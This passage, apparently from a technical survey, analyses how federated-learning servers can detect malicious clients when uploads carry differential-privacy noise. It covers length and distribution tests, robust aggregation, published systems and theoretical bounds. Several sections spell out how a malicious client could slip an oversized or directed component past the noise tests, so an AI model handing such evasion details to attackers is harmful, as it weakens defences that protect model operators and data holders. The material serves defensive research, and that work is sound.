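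### Testing whether the noise is there

In the paper's system, each client draws 16 training examples per round, scales each example's gradient to a length of exactly 1, sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate. This gives record-level privacy. The sum of the gradients has a length of at most 16, while the noise at $\varepsilon = 2$ has a length of about 117 in the paper's 21,802-parameter digit-recognition network.

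The *length test* uses a standard fact. If all $d$ coordinates of an upload $y$ are independent normal numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\lVert y \rVert^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. For large $d$ this is close to a normal distribution with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. The server accepts an upload if

$$\left|\frac{\lVert y \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} - d\right| \le 3\sqrt{2d}.$$

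For the million-parameter model with $\sigma = C = 1$, the squared length must be within 1,000,000 ± 4,243. About 99.7% of honest uploads pass, since the clipped signal adds at most 1 to the expected value. The test would remove the noiseless uploads that Krum preferred in Li and colleagues' experiments. It also catches faults well, because a bug that makes $\sigma$ wrong by even half a percent almost always pushes the upload outside the window.

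The window can still let through a component much longer than the clip bound allows. If a client adds normal noise and an extra component of length 65, which is 65 times the clip bound, the expected squared length rises by 4,225, just inside the limit. A component of length 50 would pass about nine times in ten.

A client could also send a vector of the right length that contains no noise. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* is meant to catch this. For every value $x$, the server compares the share of coordinates below $x$ with the share expected under a normal distribution, and takes the largest gap. With a million coordinates, the gap exceeds 0.00136 in only 5% of honest uploads, so the server rejects any upload with a larger gap. For example, a vector with half its coordinates at 1 and half at −1 has exactly the right length, but only 50% of its coordinates are below 1 instead of the expected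 84%, a gap of 0.34.

At this threshold, the two tests together reject about one honest upload in twenty, and the server replaces each rejected upload with zeros. With 6,500 phones, the server would discard about 340 honest uploads per round. With ten hospitals, an honest one would fail roughly every other round, too often for anybody to investigate. Lowering the distribution test's false-alarm rate to 0.1% seems a better choice for hospitals, since it would raise the permitted gap only to 0.00195.

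Neither test measures an upload's direction. The extra component of length 65 changes each coordinate by only 0.065 if it is spread evenly. If about as many coordinates go up as down, the distribution shifts by about 0.0005, well within the limit. Both tests ignore the order of the coordinates, so an honest upload would still pass if its coordinates were shuffled. A vector can have exactly the right mix of values and still extend about 800 clip bounds in a single direction. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to search an impossible number of orderings to find a harmful one. An operator should not rely on that argument, because it assumes the attacker searches by blind trial and error.

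The tests also restrict how clients train. For the digit network at $\varepsilon = 2$, the squared length of the noise is 13,607, and the server accepts values within 391 of that. Sixteen gradients that all point the same way add 256 to the squared length, which is within that range. A hundred could add 10,000, and the server would reject an honest client. The system therefore uses small batches, and it allows only one training step per upload because gradients that agree add up faster than noise over several steps. FederatedAveraging, with its many local steps, would need a different reference distribution, which Xiang and colleagues leave to future work.

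### Scoring direction with a few clean records

To judge direction, the server needs a small clean dataset, as in FLTrust. Xiang and colleagues used two labelled examples per class, so 20 images for a ten-digit task. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. The server computes a gradient $g_s$ on its clean examples.
2. It gives each upload that passed the noise tests a score equal to the dot product $y \cdot g_s$.
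3. It assumes that a share $\gamma$ of the $n$ clients is honest, averages the $\gamma n$ highest scores, and sets every score below that average to zero.
4. It adds each client's score to a running total and uses only the uploads of the $\gamma n$ clients with the highest totals.

The size of the model hardly matters, as with any test in a known direction. Suppose $g_s$ has length 1 and $\sigma = 1$, and an honest client's signal contributes 0.3 to its score while a malicious client's contributes −0.3. In one round, noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides the difference. If the server added up the scores over 100 rounds, the totals would be around 30 and −30, with a standard deviation of 10. Training on MNIST took about 1,500 rounds, with every client in every round, but a phone that contributes only twice would never build up a useful total.

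Xiang and colleagues tested the whole system on four image datasets, with privacy budgets ($\varepsilon$) from 0.125 to 2. They kept the number of honest clients at 10 or 20 and added malicious ones, which sent pure noise, trained on wrong labels or tried to reverse the combined update. When 60% of clients were malicious and sent noise, accuracy on MNIST was 86% at $\varepsilon = 0.125$, close to the 88% without attackers or defences. An earlier method reached 43% with only 10% malicious clients and a weaker privacy guarantee ($\varepsilon = 0.4$).

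The system also worked when 90% of the clients were malicious (180 of 200). Accuracy stayed near the attack-free level for $\varepsilon \ge 0.5$ but dropped noticeably on some datasets at 0.25 and 0.125. With 95% or 99% malicious clients, the system worked only at $\varepsilon = 2$. The general limit on detection allows such results because the noise protects single records, and a client that mislabels all its data changes thousands of them.

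Resilience depends heavily on how well the server's clean data matches the clients' training data. When the server used images of Japanese characters instead, the model became useless even with only 20% of clients malicious. On MNIST with mislabelling clients, its accuracy was 7%, worse than guessing. The assumed share of honest clients, $\gamma$, matters less if the server underestimates it. With half of the clients honest and $\varepsilon = 0.125$, assuming 20% gave the same 64% accuracy on a postal-digit dataset as assuming the correct 50%, but assuming 80% lowered it to 54%.

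The experiments cover only attacks on overall accuracy. Backdoors would be harder to catch, for the same reason as with FLTrust. Xiang and colleagues also tested clients that behaved honestly at first and turned malicious later, and these had little effect on accuracy. But those clients earned credit by copying honest uploads. Because the server keeps the highest totals, a client could also earn credit by exaggerating its agreement with the main task. An upper limit on the score would help. In the example above, an honest score is at most 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the server should flag a score of 10.

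### Averaging over rounds, and what it costs

The running total is one way to let small, persistent shifts add up. *Client momentum* does something similar with the whole upload. Gu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *DP-BREM*, start from an existing defence in which client $i$ sends a moving average of its gradients $g_{t,i}$:

$$m_{t,i} = (1-\beta)\,g_{t,i} + \beta\, m_{t-1,i}.$$

The server combines running averages of each client's uploads by centred clipping. With a weight of $\beta = 0.9$ on the previous average, independent variation between rounds shrinks to 23% of its original size, as if the server had averaged 19 uploads, while a constant shift keeps its full size. If a client shifts its uploads by one standard deviation in a known direction, averaging raises the chance of detecting it at a 1% false-alarm rate from 9% to 98%.

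Momentum delays detection. If a client turns malicious, only a tenth of the change appears in its momentum in the first round, rising to 65% after ten rounds and 90% after 22. A hospital's broken scanner would take just as long to show up. Momentum also slows learning from honest clients. With a privacy budget of 2 on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, DP-BREM was less accurate than a simpler system that clips without momentum. Gu and colleagues attribute this to momentum limiting what the model learns from each new round.

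Momentum also complicates the privacy calculation, because new uploads still contain information from old gradients. With $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient from round 10 still has 35% of its original weight in round 20. If each client adds noise to its gradients before averaging them, the averaging uses no extra privacy budget. But choosing clients at random no longer provides its usual privacy benefit. A client that sits out round 10 and takes part in round 20 still reveals something about its round-10 gradient, so every round counts against its budget.

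Local noise also makes malicious clients more harmful. Gu and colleagues compare how training error grows with the number $b$ of malicious clients, ignoring constants. Here $\rho$ measures how much honest gradients vary:

| Where the noise enters | Error grows with | Example: $b = 0$ | Example: $b = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $\rho\sqrt{1+b}$ | 1 | 3.2 |
| Each client's gradients | $(\rho + \sqrt{d}\,\sigma)\sqrt{1+b}$ | 1,001 | 3,165 |
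| The combined momentum, as in DP-BREM | $\rho\sqrt{1+b+\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}$ | 31.6 | 31.8 |

The examples use $\rho = \sigma = 1$ and a million parameters to show how the formulas scale, and they do not predict accuracy. With local noise, the two problems multiply. DP-BREM avoids this because a trusted server reads the clean momentum, clips it, and adds noise once to the sum. It is therefore partly a way to avoid testing noisy uploads. A second version, DP-BREM+, replaces the trusted server with cryptography.

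DP-BREM needs no extra noise to protect the older data in a client's momentum. The weights in a moving average sum to one, so a single record can change the momentum by no more than it could change one averaged gradient. If the clip bound for one record is 1 and a batch contains about 100 records, that limit is 0.01. Random selection of clients again improves privacy, because a client that the server does not pick reveals nothing that round. The published formula also includes a privacy gain from the random choice of records within each batch. That gain seems harder to justify, since a record missing from the current batch may still affect the momentum through an earlier one. An operator should have this step checked before quoting the resulting $\varepsilon$.

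In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, DP-BREM generally lost the least accuracy as the share of malicious clients grew, while the accuracy of the version with local noise fell sharply. The clip bound needs to be chosen carefully because the best value depends on the attack. The table shows accuracy on FEMNIST at $\varepsilon = 4$.

| Clients | $C = 0.5$ | $C = 1$ | $C = 2$ | $C = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
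| All honest | 62% | 65% | 63% | 63% |
| 20% push hard against the honest direction | 6% | 31% | 44% | 39% |
| 20% stay close to honest uploads | 55% | 54% | 48% | 43% |

An operator who tuned $C$ without attackers would choose 1. One who tested only the subtle attack would choose 0.5, but the crude attack destroys the model at that bound. A bound of 2 gives the best worst-case result.

DP-BREM suits hospitals better than phones because every client has to compute a gradient in every round to keep its momentum current, even when the server does not use it.

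### Clustering and reconstruction

Some detectors keep the usual comparison between clients but try to make it tolerate noise. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Malicious Clients and Honest-but-Curious Servers* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes DPAD, which maps each noisy upload to a point in two dimensions, preserving the distances between uploads as well as possible. It then groups points that lie within a radius of $k\sigma + r$ of one another and keeps the largest group. Since $k$ and $r$ are constants, the radius grows with the noise level $\sigma$. Le and colleagues argue that noise moves about as many points into any region of the map as out of it, so it hardly changes where points are dense.

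That argument works for moderate noise. In the million-parameter example, every pair of uploads is 1,414 apart, give or take 1. At most three points can be equally far from one another on a flat map, so a map of 100 such uploads would mostly show distortion.

Le and colleagues tested DPAD with 100 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The share of honest uploads among those DPAD kept approached 100% as training went on. About 30% of the clients were malicious in the tests with reversed signs or extra noise, and a third test used a backdoor. Le and colleagues do not report how many honest uploads DPAD rejected. A filter that kept only a few uploads, all of them honest, would score just as well on this measure.

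The noise was also weak. In a comparison run with a fixed noise scale, the noise scales added up to 1.98 over 99 rounds, or apparently 0.02 per round. With a clip bound of 20 and a learning rate of 0.1, the paper's formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 200 per round, which is practically no privacy. The system that included DPAD used even less noise in total. For the simplest model tested, with 7,850 parameters, noise at a scale of 0.02 has a length of about 1.8, while the clipped signal can have a length of up to 2. DPAD's results therefore provide little evidence about uploads in which noise dominates.

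Their system also saves privacy budget by letting a client resend its previous upload when little has changed, which happened for 35% of uploads. But the client bases this choice on its private data, and the server can see when an upload repeats, so the choice reveals information about that data that the stated budget doesn't count.

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. One trained on normal examples should reconstruct abnormal ones badly. Alonso and Alishahi, in *Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, tested this on MNIST with up to 5,000 manipulated images. They judged images in batches of 200 by reconstruction accuracy when $\varepsilon$ was low, and one at a time by reconstruction error when $\varepsilon$ was high.

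| Privacy budget | Manipulated images caught | Normal images discarded |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 1 | 77.7% | 83.6% |
| $\varepsilon$ from 5 to 30 | 95.7% | 41.0% |

The top row is worse than chance, since discarding 83.6% of all images at random would catch 83.6% of the manipulated ones. Alonso and Alishahi call the method unreliable below $\varepsilon = 5$, but even above that it discards a lot of honest data. Despite the paper's title, the detector scored images, not uploads. A server in federated learning never receives the images, so these figures don't show how an autoencoder would perform on noisy parameter vectors.

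### Whether larger networks help or hurt

Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the million-parameter example: noise interferes *less* with identifying malicious clients as the network grows. Their server computes, for each client's noisy upload $g_k$,

$$d_k = \frac{1}{M}\,\lVert g_k - \bar g \rVert,$$

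where $\bar g$ is the average upload and $M$ the number of parameters. It splits the distances into two groups and treats the smaller group as malicious. The noise contributes about $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$ to $d_k$. With $\sigma = 1$, that is 0.01 for 10,000 parameters and 0.001 for a million, so the noise does appear to fade.

However, the formula divides everything by $M$, including the difference the server is looking for. If clipping limits the length of the whole upload to 1, a malicious signal contributes on the order of $1/M$, which shrinks faster than the noise as $M$ grows. The cosine similarities and distances in the earlier example compare signal and noise directly, and dividing both by the same number does not change that comparison.

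Aggarwal and colleagues also clip differently, limiting each coordinate separately, so the total length of an upload can grow with the size of the model. The next table shows how much a malicious client's signal raises the squared distance, in standard deviations of the noise ($\sigma = 1$).

| Parameters | Signal has total length 1 | Signal is 0.1 in every coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.7 |
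| 100,000 | 0.002 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 7.1 |

The last column supports their conclusion, but only while σ stays the same. If a single record can change every coordinate by a fixed amount, its total effect grows with $\sqrt{M}$, and σ must grow at the same rate to keep the same $\varepsilon$. Going from 10,000 to a million parameters would raise σ from 1 to 10 and reduce the 7.1 to 0.07. Larger networks therefore make malicious clients easier to find only if the operator accepts weaker privacy.

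The experiments do show noise getting in the way. Aggarwal and colleagues used ten clients with similar data, up to three of them malicious. When they reduced $\varepsilon$ from 10 to 0.1, the gap in $d_k$ between malicious and honest clients fell by 48% on a set of computer-network traffic and by 81% on traffic from internet-connected devices. The 100 runs that measured how accurately the method identified malicious clients used minimal noise. Even then, the choice of layer mattered. The last encoder layer of their traffic model separated the clients well, and an earlier layer did not separate them at all. When a malicious client poisoned only 5% of its data, the method barely found it. (Three of the researchers work at Nokia, which has filed for a patent on the algorithms.)

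The paper's other approach, which may be more useful, is to test the newly combined model before searching for a culprit. The server runs the model on private test data and raises an alarm if its error rate jumps. Averaging has already removed much of the noise by then. In 100 runs with poisoned data, this test was right 98.5% of the time on the network traffic, 96.5% on MNIST and 87.5% on the device traffic. Strong noise still narrowed the gap between normal and poisoned models by 33% to 41%. If the server has no test data, clients can report how much their own error has changed, which revealed the attack one round later. Either way, the server can detect a problem before identifying its source, and keep the previous model while it investigates.

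## Choosing who adds the noise

The tests in the last section worked poorly because clients add noise before the server sees their uploads. Adding the noise elsewhere changes what the server can inspect and whom the clients have to trust.

| Noise | What the server can test | Whom clients must trust | If a malicious client skips the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Every upload, without noise | The server | It has nothing to skip |
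| Local | Every upload, with its full noise | Nobody | Its upload can outweigh honest ones |
| Distributed | The sum, and the model it produces | The encryption, and enough other clients | The total noise is slightly too small |

With distributed noise, each phone's share of the noise gives its own upload almost no privacy. If 6,500 phones together produce noise with σ = 7C, each phone's share has a σ of 7C/√6,500, or about 0.087C, in every coordinate. This gives the upload a μ of about 11.5, on a scale where Dong and colleagues treat a μ of 3 as basically non-private. The phones therefore have to hide their uploads, and the server has to check vectors it can't read. The noise would also disturb any test based on distances, because in a model with a million parameters, each phone's share is still 87 times as long as the clip bound.

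If 10% of the phones leave out their shares, the total noise falls by about 5%. Honest phones can make up for this by each adding about 5% more.

### Where Google's keyboard adds its noise

Those figures match the settings of a real system, Gboard. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates its use of federated learning to 2017 and its formal privacy guarantees to 2022. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that use central noise with client-level privacy. Each phone clips its own upload, and the server combines at least 6,500 uploads per round and adds noise with a multiplier of 7. The British English model had a clip bound of 5, so the noise had a standard deviation of 35 on the sum and about 0.005 on the average.

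The 2017 accounting method assumed that the server picks clients at random, which Google can't guarantee when phones take part only while charging. The newer algorithm adds noise to running totals across rounds and limits how often each phone contributes. In most of these models, a timer stopped a phone from taking part again for two to six days, and each phone contributed at most two to eight times, depending on the model. For the models that re-rank suggestions, ε was between 5.1 and 9.6.

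Two of the models, for US English and for Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation. The server still added the noise after obtaining the sum, unlike in the distributed-noise combination described earlier. Secure aggregation made training notably slower and prevented the server from repeating the clipping that phones were supposed to do. For the other models, the server could in principle run any test designed for clean uploads.

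In the white paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) expected trusted execution environments to play a larger role. The English model that Daly and colleagues later trained inside one took three weeks, compared with two months for its predecessor.

### The incompatibility result of 2021

Local noise needs neither a trusted server nor encryption, and much of the theory started there. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, asked whether robust aggregation rules keep their guarantees when honest clients add noise. The usual proofs require

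$$\frac{\text{typical distance of an honest upload from the true gradient}}{\text{length of the true gradient}} \le k,$$

where $k$ depends on the rule and shrinks as the share of malicious clients grows. Krum's condition, given earlier, has this form.

If a client averages the gradients of $b$ records and adds noise, the noise raises the numerator to at least

$$\sqrt{d}\cdot\frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon},$$

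while clipping keeps the true gradient no longer than $C$. For minimum diameter averaging, which keeps the $n-f$ uploads that lie closest together, $k = (n-f)/(\sqrt{8}f)$. Putting these together, the condition can hold only if

$$\frac{f}{n} \le \frac{cb}{8\sqrt d + cb}, \qquad c = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\ln(1.25/\delta)}}.$$

Without the constants, the limit is $b/(\sqrt d + b)$, or about 9% for a batch of 100 records and a million parameters. Including the constants, with ε = 1 and δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>, lowers it to 0.36%, or one client in 275. That ε covers only a single training step.

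Other rules do worse. In the same example, again ignoring constants, the trimmed mean tolerates about 1%. Krum and the median need batches of at least $\sqrt{nd}$ records, which is 10,000 for 100 clients. For ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues estimate that even minimum diameter averaging needs batches of over 5,000.

They also trained a model with only 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites, using 11 clients, of which five could be malicious. Batches of 10 records were enough when there was no noise or attack. With batches of 50, training could withstand either noise or attacks alone, but the combination noticeably weakened the protection. With batches of 500, it withstood both together.

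"Incompatible" overstates this result. The condition is *sufficient* for the proof, so a system that violates it may still work. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, showed that no rule can satisfy the condition with any amount of privacy noise, so an operator can't use it to tell which systems will work. As with Krum's condition, the condition fails near the end of training, when the gradient shrinks but the noise doesn't.

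The follow-up therefore requires the condition only where the gradient is longer than $\eta$. Training then gets close to a good model instead of reaching it exactly, and $\eta^2$ must be at least on the order of $d\ln(1/\delta)/(bm\varepsilon)$, where $m$ is the number of training records. Larger batches and a well-chosen rule gave reasonable accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The researchers now describe their original definition of resilience as restrictive and refer readers to a later analysis.

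### A tight bound for local noise

That later analysis is Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. They consider $n$ clients with $m$ records each, of whom $f$ are malicious, under record-level privacy against an honest-but-curious server. Up to constants and logarithms, any algorithm has a training error of at least

$$\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f G^2}{n},$$

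where $G$ measures heterogeneity: the typical distance between one honest client's gradient and the honest average. The table gives each term for 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, with 1,000 records each, a million parameters and ε = 1.

| Term | What causes the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $d/(n(\varepsilon m)^2)$ | Privacy noise, even if every client is honest | 0.01 |
| $f/(n(\varepsilon m)^2)$ | Malicious clients hiding in the noise | 0.0000001 |
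| $f G^2/n$ | Malicious clients posing as unusual honest ones | $0.1\,G^2$ |

These values only illustrate scale. For these numbers, the lower bound's proof requires ε below about 0.007, and it concerns the simple problem of estimating an average. The same paper gives an algorithm for strongly convex (well-behaved) training problems whose error matches the bound up to a logarithm, and that guarantee does cover ε = 1.

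The middle term, the error that privacy and robustness cause jointly, is surprisingly small. Let the noise in each upload have variance $s^2$ per coordinate, with $s^2$ proportional to $1/(\varepsilon^2 m^2)$. Averaging reduces this variance to $s^2/n$, so the total squared error from noise over all $d$ coordinates is $ds^2/n$. Malicious clients that want to stay hidden can shift the average only about as far as the spread of the honest uploads allows. If the rule examines the spread in *every* direction, the squared shift is at most about $(f/n)s^2$, with no factor of $d$. The noise therefore adds at least about $d/f$ times as much squared error as the hidden shift, or 100,000 times as much in the example.

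A median or trimmed mean treats each coordinate separately, so the attackers can shift all of them a little at once. The proven bound for such rules has an extra factor of $d$ in the middle term. In the example, this factor raises that term from 0.0000001 to 0.1, ten times the error from privacy alone.

The rule that achieves the small joint error is impractical because it examines every possible group of $n-f$ clients to find the one whose uploads vary least along the direction in which they vary most. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, it would have to examine about 17 trillion groups.

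Heterogeneity probably matters most in a hospital system. With ten hospitals, one of them compromised, and 10,000 records at each, the terms are 0.001, 0.000000001 and $0.1\,G^2$. Unless the hospitals' gradients are very similar, agreeing on scanner settings and labelling rules would help more than reducing the noise. These terms describe the model's overall error on honest clients' data. That error can be small even if the server can't identify the malicious clients or notice a backdoor.

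Most proofs in this area assume that gradients never exceed a fixed length, which is false even for simple quadratic functions. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and covers non-convex problems, such as training neural networks. Each client clips the difference between its current momentum and a running estimate of it, then adds noise. As the estimate improves, the difference shrinks and clipping distorts it less.

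The weaker assumptions come with a weaker guarantee. With $h$ honest clients and a share $q$ of malicious ones, the error depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt h\,\varepsilon} + \sqrt{cq}\,\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{cq},$$

where $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule. Islamov and colleagues call their analysis essentially tight because the bound resembles the 2023 one. However, its middle term still contains $d$. With 90 honest clients, 10 malicious ones and $c = 1$, the joint cost is three times the cost of privacy alone. The proof allows any standard robust rule, including those that consider only total spread, which probably explains the difference.

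They also point out that the published error bound for DP-BREM, the momentum method from the last section, contradicts the known lower bound. The proof of DP-BREM's bound assumes that all honest clients' momentum follows the same distribution. An operator whose clients hold different data should expect larger errors than that bound suggests.

### What filtering costs a trusted server

With central noise, the server receives uploads without noise, removes any that fail its checks, averages the rest and adds noise once. The amount of noise depends on the result's *sensitivity*, which is the most it can move when one client's data changes. For a plain average of $n$ uploads clipped to length $C$, the sensitivity is $2C/n$. Filtering can raise it sharply, because one client's upload may determine which *other* uploads the server removes.

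For example, let $C = 1$ and suppose three clients send −1 and three send 1. If a seventh client switches from −1 to 1, the result of a filter that keeps only the larger group also switches from −1 to 1, as does the median. The plain average moves only from −1/7 to 1/7. The filtered result therefore needs seven times as much noise as the average, and with the same split among 6,501 phones it would need 6,501 times as much. Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, so the noise must cover this case even though real uploads rarely divide so evenly.

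The trimmed mean changes more gradually. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, bound its sensitivity by

$$\frac{2C}{n}\sqrt{1 + \frac{4(2+\nu)^2}{\nu^2}\cdot\frac{f}{n}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{n}{f} - 2.$$

Compared with a plain average, this means 27% more noise if the server plans for 10% malicious clients, 2.2 times as much for 25%, and 6.4 times as much for 40%. An operator who sets $f$ higher than necessary to be safe gets extra noise in every round, even when no attacker is present.

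Some checks don't depend on any other client's data, such as a length limit fixed in advance or a comparison with the server's clean data or the client's earlier uploads. Under client-level privacy, these checks need no extra noise if the server divides the sum by a fixed number instead of by the number of uploads it kept.

Discarding uploads that exceed a limit is a bigger problem under record-level privacy. One record might normally change an upload by a hundredth of its length, but if it pushes the upload over the limit, the server discards the whole upload. Clipping avoids this jump because it only slightly shortens an upload that is just over the limit.

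### The November 2026 optimum

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues also worked out the best possible accuracy for client-level privacy with a trusted server. For any algorithm, the squared length of the gradient that remains after training is at least on the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}G^2 + \Big(1+\frac{f}{n}\Big)\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}.$$

The first term comes from the familiar difficulty of telling attackers from unusual honest clients. The second comes from privacy, and malicious clients increase it only modestly. If 10% of clients are malicious, the second term is 1.1/0.9², or about 1.36, times as large as it would be with none.

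The number of clients matters, but the number of records per client doesn't appear, since in the worst case all of a client's records are copies of one another. If the model has a million parameters, ε = 1 and $G = 1$, and we ignore the logarithm, the second term is over 100 with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. That is too large for useful training. The term falls to about 0.01 with 10,000 clients and the same share of attackers.

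Their algorithm, ByzULDP, nearly reaches this bound. In each round:

1. Every client clips its gradient to length $C$, updates its momentum and sends it.
2. The server mixes each client's momentum with the previous round's noisy result, which gets weight $\beta$.
3. It takes the trimmed mean of these mixtures.
4. It adds Gaussian noise, updates the model and keeps the noisy result for the next round.

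Mixing multiplies the sensitivity by $1-\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.9$ the server adds a tenth of the noise, but each round's new uploads also get only a tenth of the weight. Since the server adds the same vector to every mixture, step 3 gives the same answer as mixing *after* taking the trimmed mean. The method therefore amounts to smoothing noisy results over several rounds. This smoothing matters for the proof because, without it, the error bound for neural networks grows with the number of rounds.

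For strongly convex problems, ByzULDP matches the lower bound up to constants and a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. A gap remains for neural networks.

In experiments with 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, each client held images from only two of the ten classes in MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Once the server added privacy noise, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping gave meaningful accuracy within this framework, and the trimmed mean did better. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median failed, and their sensitivity does not fall as the number of clients grows. An operator who would accept either the median or the trimmed mean in an ordinary system should choose the trimmed mean here.

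It is hard to find a practical system that fits ByzULDP, which needs thousands of clients and uses all of them in every round. Hospitals can take part in every round, but there are too few of them. Phones take part too rarely.

### When robustness and privacy help each other

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) showed how to turn a robust estimator into a private one when the server is trusted. This seems to be the opposite of the 2021 result.

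The construction scores each possible answer by the smallest number of records that someone would have to change for the robust estimator to produce it. It picks an answer at random, strongly favouring low scores. This gives privacy because changing one person's record changes any score by at most one, which hardly affects the probabilities. The answer is also accurate, because a robust estimator gives a bad answer only after many changes. With ε = 1 and the usual weighting, an answer that requires 20 changes is about 22,000 times less likely than one that requires none.

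In the other direction, Georgiev and Hopkins proved in 2022 that sufficiently accurate private algorithms are automatically robust. Suppose an algorithm has ε = 0.1 for each record, with δ near zero, and gives a bad answer in 0.1% of runs. If an attacker changes 20 records, the bound on that probability rises by a factor of $e^{2}$, to 0.74%. With 50 changed records, it rises to about 15%. The same reasoning gave the earlier guarantee that central noise limits what one attacker can do to the final model. Researchers now use both directions as standard tools, as in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026).

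The connection between privacy and robustness has limits even with a trusted server. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) explains that privacy has to hold for every dataset, while robustness makes sense only under assumptions about what honest data looks like. Privacy also requires that every record, whether ordinary or an outlier, have little influence. The filter with seven clients fails both of these privacy requirements. Hopkins and colleagues' construction runs efficiently only in some important special cases, such as estimating the mean of normally distributed data, which is very different from training a neural network.

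Allouah and colleagues reconcile the two lines of work in their 2023 paper. Robustness and privacy support each other if the only requirement is that the published model not reveal the data, because the server can then run a robust method on uploads without noise. They conflict if the data must also be hidden from the server, which then has to separate attackers from honest clients after noise has obscured the uploads of both.

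### Noise that cancels between clients

*Correlated noise* is a compromise for when clients don't trust the server. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) introduces a version called CafCor. As with the masks in secure aggregation, each pair of clients uses a shared secret seed to generate numbers that one client adds and the other subtracts. In CafCor these numbers are Gaussian noise, and each client also adds a little independent noise.

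Unlike the masks, this noise has a limited size, so the server can read every upload in noisy form and filter it.

Suppose there are 100 clients, and each pair's shared noise and each client's own noise have standard deviation $s$. Every upload then contains noise with standard deviation $10s$ per coordinate. If the server averages all 100 uploads, the shared noise cancels and only $0.1s$ remains, compared with $1.0s$ if each client had added the same amount of independent noise. This makes the average more accurate but does not help a test of individual uploads, because each upload is as noisy as it would be with local noise.

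Filtering reduces that benefit. If the server removes ten uploads, the noise they shared with the other 90 no longer cancels, and the average contains about $0.35s$ of noise. A phone that loses its connection has the same effect.

CafCor's filter replaces the impractical search through 17 trillion groups:

1. The server finds the direction in which the uploads spread most.
2. It reduces each upload's weight according to how far the upload lies from the average along that direction. The farthest one drops to zero.
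3. It repeats this at most $2f$ times and returns the weighted average from the pass with the smallest spread.

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues criticise the filter as slow, because the exact version takes time proportional to $d^3$. The experiments in the CafCor paper used an approximation whose running time grows only slightly faster than $d$.

The table compares the error due to client-level privacy for 10,000 clients, a million parameters and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

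| Noise | Error grows with | 10 malicious | 1,000 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | $d/n$ | 100 | 100 |
| Correlated | $(f+1)\,d/n^2$ | 0.11 | 10 |
| Central, with ByzULDP | $(1+f/n)\,d/n^2$ | 0.010 | 0.011 |

Correlated noise comes close to central noise when there are few attackers, but loses most of its advantage when there are many. With a trimmed mean instead of CafCor's filter, the bound for correlated noise is $fd/n$, which is worse than the bound for local noise if there is more than one attacker.

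In tests with 100 clients, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST. A system with central noise and no attackers was equally accurate, while one with local noise reached about 30% at most. If the malicious clients gave the server all their seeds, CafCor's accuracy on MNIST fell by 8 percentage points because the honest clients needed more noise.

However, the privacy guarantee in these tests was extremely weak. ε ranged from 26.4 to 39.6, and even at 26.4 the guarantee allows one client's participation to make an outcome up to about 300 billion times as likely. The comparison between methods may still be informative, but no operator should present ε values this high as protection.

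Correlated noise also depends on a stable group of clients. Each pair of clients shares a seed, so a hundred clients need 4,950 seeds, which they can set up once. A round of 6,500 phones would need 21 million, and most of the phones in the next round would be different. The method therefore suits organisations that take part in every round. With only ten hospitals, record-level privacy is a more realistic goal than the client-level guarantee that CafCor was tested with.

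## Checking uploads the server cannot read

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the uploads, so it cannot run any test that needs individual uploads. It cannot clip an upload, measure its distance or angle to the others, take a median, or compare a hospital's upload with last week's. It can still test the sum and the resulting model, but neither test shows which client caused a problem.

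The masked messages in the earlier three-client example were 33, 29 and 54, and the true sum was 16. If client 3 adds 30 and sends 84 instead, the sum becomes 46. The server has no reason to suspect the change, because 84 looks as random as 54. A software fault can do more damage. If a client applies the wrong mask, the masks no longer cancel, and every coordinate of the sum becomes random. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) notes that the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct sum.

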